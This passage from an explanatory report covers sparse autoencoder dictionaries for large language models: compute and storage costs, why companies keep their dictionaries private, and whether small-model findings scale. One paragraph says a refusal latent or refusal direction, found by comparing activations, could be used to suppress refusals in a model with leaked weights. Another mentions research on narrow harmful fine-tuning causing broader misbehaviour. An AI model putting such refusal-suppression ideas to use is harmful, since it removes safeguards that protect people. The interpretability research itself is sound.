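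A bigger model usually has a longer vector and more layers. Within the GPT-4 family, Gao and colleagues found that bigger models also need wider dictionaries to reach the same error, and wider dictionaries need more text. On GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for a dictionary to converge grew roughly as the dictionary's width to the power 0.65, slightly faster than on GPT-2 small. Total compute therefore grows as the width to the power 1.65, so doubling the width takes about 3.1 times as much compute and increasing it tenfold takes about 45 times as much. Gao and colleagues point out that this trend has to break eventually, because each latent would learn from fewer and fewer tokens.

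The next table uses Gemma Scope's figures to estimate the cost of a full suite for a 70B model. Nobody has published such a suite. The estimate assumes the dimensions of Llama 3.3 70B, a width of 131K, 8 billion tokens and, as in Gemma Scope, four or five sparsity levels per position (4.5 in the calculation).

| | Gemma 2 9B | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | 42 × 3 = 126 | 80 × 3 = 240 |
| Length of the activation vector | 3,584 | 8,192 |
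| Storage for one position | 104 TiB | 238 TiB |
| Storage for all positions | 13 PiB | 56 PiB |
| Operations for one dictionary | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ | 1.0 × 10²⁰ |
| Operations for the whole set | 2.6 × 10²² | 1.1 × 10²³ |

The 70B suite would need nearly three times as much storage as Gemma Scope, but a little over half of what Google stored for Gemma Scope 2. Training it would take nearly twice the compute that Google reports for all of Gemma Scope. If the chips ran at about 51% of peak speed, as Lieberum and colleagues' did, one machine with eight TPUv3 chips would need about seven years to train the suite, and 80 such machines would need about a month.

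A suite of the same quality as Gemma Scope would probably take more compute. With the same expansion factor as the 9B model's 131K dictionaries, each dictionary would have about 300,000 latents, which would require about 14 billion training tokens according to the GPT-4 trend. Training the suite would take about 4.4 × 10²³ operations, more than OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

A group that accepted one sparsity level and stored no activations could spend much less. OpenMOSS trained dictionaries this way, and *Llama Scope* estimates that training two widths separately adds one to two rounds of generating the activations. A 70B model needs more hardware than the single A100 OpenMOSS used, because the model takes up 141 GB at 16-bit precision and training a 131K dictionary takes another 34 GB. Running the model on a token also takes about as many operations as training 11 dictionaries on that token,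 so it makes sense to train many at once. Two machines with eight 80 GB GPUs each could hold the model and 24 dictionaries, so ten passes over the text would cover all 240 positions. At an optimistic 400 trillion operations per second per GPU, the job would take about 65 days. Few university groups can reserve 16 such GPUs for two months, but a company or a national computing centre could.

For the company that trained the model, the additional compute is modest. Training a 70B model on 15 trillion tokens, about what Meta reports for Llama 3.1, takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the larger set in the table would add about 2%. Gemma Scope took about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B. Part of the difference is that a model's weights grow roughly with the square of n, while a dictionary of fixed width grows in proportion to n.

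### Unpublished dictionaries for Claude and GPT-4

Anthropic and OpenAI have trained very wide dictionaries for their closed models but kept the weights private. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, and Gao and colleagues describe OpenAI's for GPT-4.

| | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Residual stream, middle layer | Residual stream, five sixths of the way through |
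| Widths | 1M, 4M, 34M | 128K, 1M, 16M |
| Activation rule | ReLU | TopK |
| Training text | Private | Private; 40 billion tokens for the widest |
| Dead latents in the widest | About 65% | 7% |

Each company chose a single layer, as Goodfire did for Llama 3.3 70B, but used far more latents. If GPT-4's activation vector were as long as that of Llama 3.3 70B, the 16-million-latent dictionary would have about 275 billion parameters.

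Even this dictionary's reconstruction loses a lot of information. When Gao and colleagues substituted it for GPT-4's activations, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. The dictionary still scores 98.2% on recovered loss, the lenient measure on which Neuronpedia's layer-12 dictionary scored 99%.

More compute would reduce the error slowly. The conference version of the paper by Gao and colleagues gives the trend for GPT-4 as

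error = 0.09 + 0.056 · C^(−0.084)

where C is the compute for training the dictionary as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Halving the second term would take about 3,800 times as much compute, and the 0.09 would remain. OpenAI estimates that a full map of the concepts in a frontier model might need billions or trillions of latents.

Both companies have continued to use unpublished dictionaries. In 2025 OpenAI used one for GPT-4o to study why fine-tuning a model on harmful answers in one narrow area can make it misbehave more generally. Anthropic also describes work with sparse autoencoder latents in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which covers its pre-release tests of the model.

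### Why the weights stay private

In its GPT-4 announcement, OpenAI lists what it released but doesn't explain why it withheld the GPT-4 weights. The explanations below are therefore mostly inferences from what companies have done.

The simplest explanation for leaving out flagship models is that a dictionary is of little use without the model's activations. The encoder needs the model's internal vector as input, but a commercial API returns text, so nobody outside OpenAI could run the GPT-4 dictionary on even one sentence. This is a direct inference from how a dictionary works. A few kinds of research would still be possible with the dictionary's weights alone. Leask and colleagues trained their meta-SAE only on decoder directions, and Brzozowski and Chung's check for unstable latents needs only the encoder and decoder weights.

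A flagship model's autoencoder files would also disclose the length of its activation vector, because each encoder row has one weight per entry in that vector. Outsiders could use the length to estimate the model's size. A conventional dense transformer with L layers and vector length n has about 12 · L · n² weights apart from its token embeddings, which gives 64 billion for the dimensions of Llama 3.3 70B. *Llama Scope*'s comparison table marks the expansion factors of the Claude and GPT-4 dictionaries as "Proprietary". The dictionaries' widths are public, so anyone who knew the expansion factor could divide the width by it to get the vector's length.

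That label comes from OpenMOSS, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have given it as a reason. However, the explanation fits how Gao and colleagues report their results. They give the layer as a fraction of GPT-4's depth and the compute as a fraction of its pretraining compute, which avoids disclosing either total. This is probably the best supported of the inferred reasons. But vector length alone can be a poor guide to model size, since Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen3 30B-A3B have vectors of the same length.

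Companies have publicly raised concerns about misuse when releasing dictionaries for open models. The Qwen team acknowledges in *Qwen-Scope* that interpretability research "does not yet provide sufficient safeguards against misuse", and Goodfire removed latents for graphic criminal content before its release. Both still published their dictionaries. Someone could use a latent to suppress refusals, but only by changing the model's activations while it runs, which an ordinary API customer can't do. The risk would become real if the model's weights leaked. Even then, an attacker could look for a refusal direction without a dictionary, by comparing average activations on refused and accepted requests.

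Training costs don't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic keep their finished dictionaries private, since they had already paid for them and hosting a file of about a terabyte costs little. Lieberum and colleagues cite the high cost of training, but as a limit on researchers outside industry. Cost can explain why a company never trained a dictionary, and it better explains why OpenAI's and Anthropic's dictionaries cover one layer each.

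Companies may also withhold their flagship models' dictionaries because they have commercial value, though this is also an inference. Goodfire kept its labels inside a paid product, and the Qwen team presents its dictionaries as tools for improving a model's training. But a competitor could not apply GPT-4's dictionary to its own model, and OpenAI has already published the training method and code. A company could also release a dictionary's weights and still sell the labels and model access that make the weights useful, as Goodfire did.

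### Goodfire's and Qwen's choices as a test

Goodfire's two dictionaries for DeepSeek R1 help separate the effects of model size and secrecy. Goodfire, an outside company, could record R1's activations itself because DeepSeek had published the model's weights. The dictionaries revealed nothing about R1's dimensions that DeepSeek's files did not already show. R1 has 671 billion parameters, so it would be among the last models to get a public dictionary if size were the main obstacle. Size may still explain why Goodfire covered one layer of 61.

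However, developers do not always release the sparse autoencoders they train on open-weight models. Goodfire trained one for Kimi K2, another very large open model, but does not list it among its releases. Kimi K2's dimensions were also public, so Goodfire must have had a reason other than keeping them secret, perhaps a commercial one or a lack of time to prepare a release.

It is harder to tell why the Qwen team left out two open Qwen3.5 models, with 122 billion and 397 billion parameters. The team gave no reason, and secrecy can't explain it because Alibaba had published both models. Compute is also a doubtful explanation, because the compute needed to train a dictionary depends on the length of the activation vector, not on the model's total size. The 35B-A3B model has an activation vector of 2,048 entries and 40 layers, while the dense 27B model has a vector of 5,120 entries and 64 layers.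 By the formula above, the released dictionaries for the 27B model took about four times as much compute per token as those for the 35B-A3B model, including the compute used to run each model.

The two larger models would have needed much more memory to run, but their dictionaries may not have been especially expensive. The team may have left them out because it expected few people to use them. Someone without the hardware to run a 397B model can do little with its dictionaries, which is a milder form of the problem with closed models.

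Similarly, both of Google's suites cover Gemma, whose weights anyone can download, and not Gemini, which is closed.

### Viewers and hosted access

OpenAI offers a partial substitute, a public viewer that shows texts that activate the latents of its GPT-4 dictionary. One latent responds to phrases about things being flawed, especially people. Its excerpts include a parent's reflections on imperfect days and a programmer's remark that all software systems have warts. A visitor can judge whether the excerpts have something in common, but can't test the latent on a new sentence.

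A set of activating excerpts can support a label that is too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature from earlier work that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" got a high score, although the feature does not respond to the word in general. Excerpts chosen because they activate the feature would not show this mistake, but a visitor to Neuronpedia could see it immediately by typing "bus stop".

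The GPT-4 latents especially need checking. OpenAI warns that many of its latents have no clear pattern, or also activate on text unrelated to the concept they usually represent. Gao and colleagues looked at random activations as well as the strongest ones, and found this problem especially in GPT-4.

A hosted encoder would be more useful than a viewer. The company would run the model on a researcher's text and return the index and strength of each active latent, as Neuronpedia does for Llama 3.3 70B. The company would not have to release the activation vectors or the dictionary's weights. Researchers could then look for counterexamples to a latent's label, though they still couldn't measure the reconstruction error or train a second dictionary from another seed.

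Researchers could also run those tests under supervision on the company's own machines. The company would still decide who gets access and perhaps what they may publish, so this would be a weaker check on its claims than a public download.

### Do results on small models carry over?

Researchers who study open models often hope their findings also apply to the closed models that most people use. The basic method does work on closed models. Anthropic first demonstrated it on a layer of 512 neurons, and eight months later Templeton and colleagues reported interpretable latents in Claude 3 Sonnet. Gao and colleagues report qualitatively similar results whenever they ran an experiment on both GPT-2 small and GPT-4.

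In all five models the Qwen team tested, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families, a Chinese latent became more active before the model switched into Chinese unprompted. This is better evidence that the effect holds across model families than that it holds in much larger models. Absorption also seems likely to occur in larger models, because Chanin and colleagues found it in every dictionary they tested and the sparsity penalty favors it.

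The size of an effect is less likely to carry over to another model than its direction. Steering with the latent for unknown names had a weaker effect in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B than in Gemma 2 2B. Compared with plain fine-tuning, the Qwen team's extra training term cut unwanted Chinese text by 72% in a 1.7B model but by 31% in an 8B one.

The ranking of two methods can reverse from one model to another. Transcoders did better than MLP SAEs on GPT-2 small and worse on Gemma 2, although differences in training might explain this. Matryoshka dictionaries were better at removing gender information on Gemma 2 2B but not on the much smaller Pythia 160M. A laboratory choosing a design for a flagship model would therefore have good reason to rerun these comparisons instead of relying on results from a small model.

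Other findings have no counterpart in a small model. Refusals, for example, do not occur in GPT-2 small. According to *Llama Scope*, Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet were trained on text but also worked on images. Nobody could have discovered that with a text-only model. Goodfire first saw stronger steering bring back a model's original behaviour in DeepSeek R1.

Gemma Scope 2 makes it easier to measure how results change with model size, because Google used much the same recipe on five models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The study of memory circuits used two of these models and found much clearer circuits for reading and writing in the 4B model than in the 1B one. By using all five, a researcher could see whether an effect grows, levels off or fades over a hundredfold range of sizes. Predicting the effect's strength in a flagship model would still require extrapolation,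 but the researcher could extrapolate from a trend instead of from a single small model.
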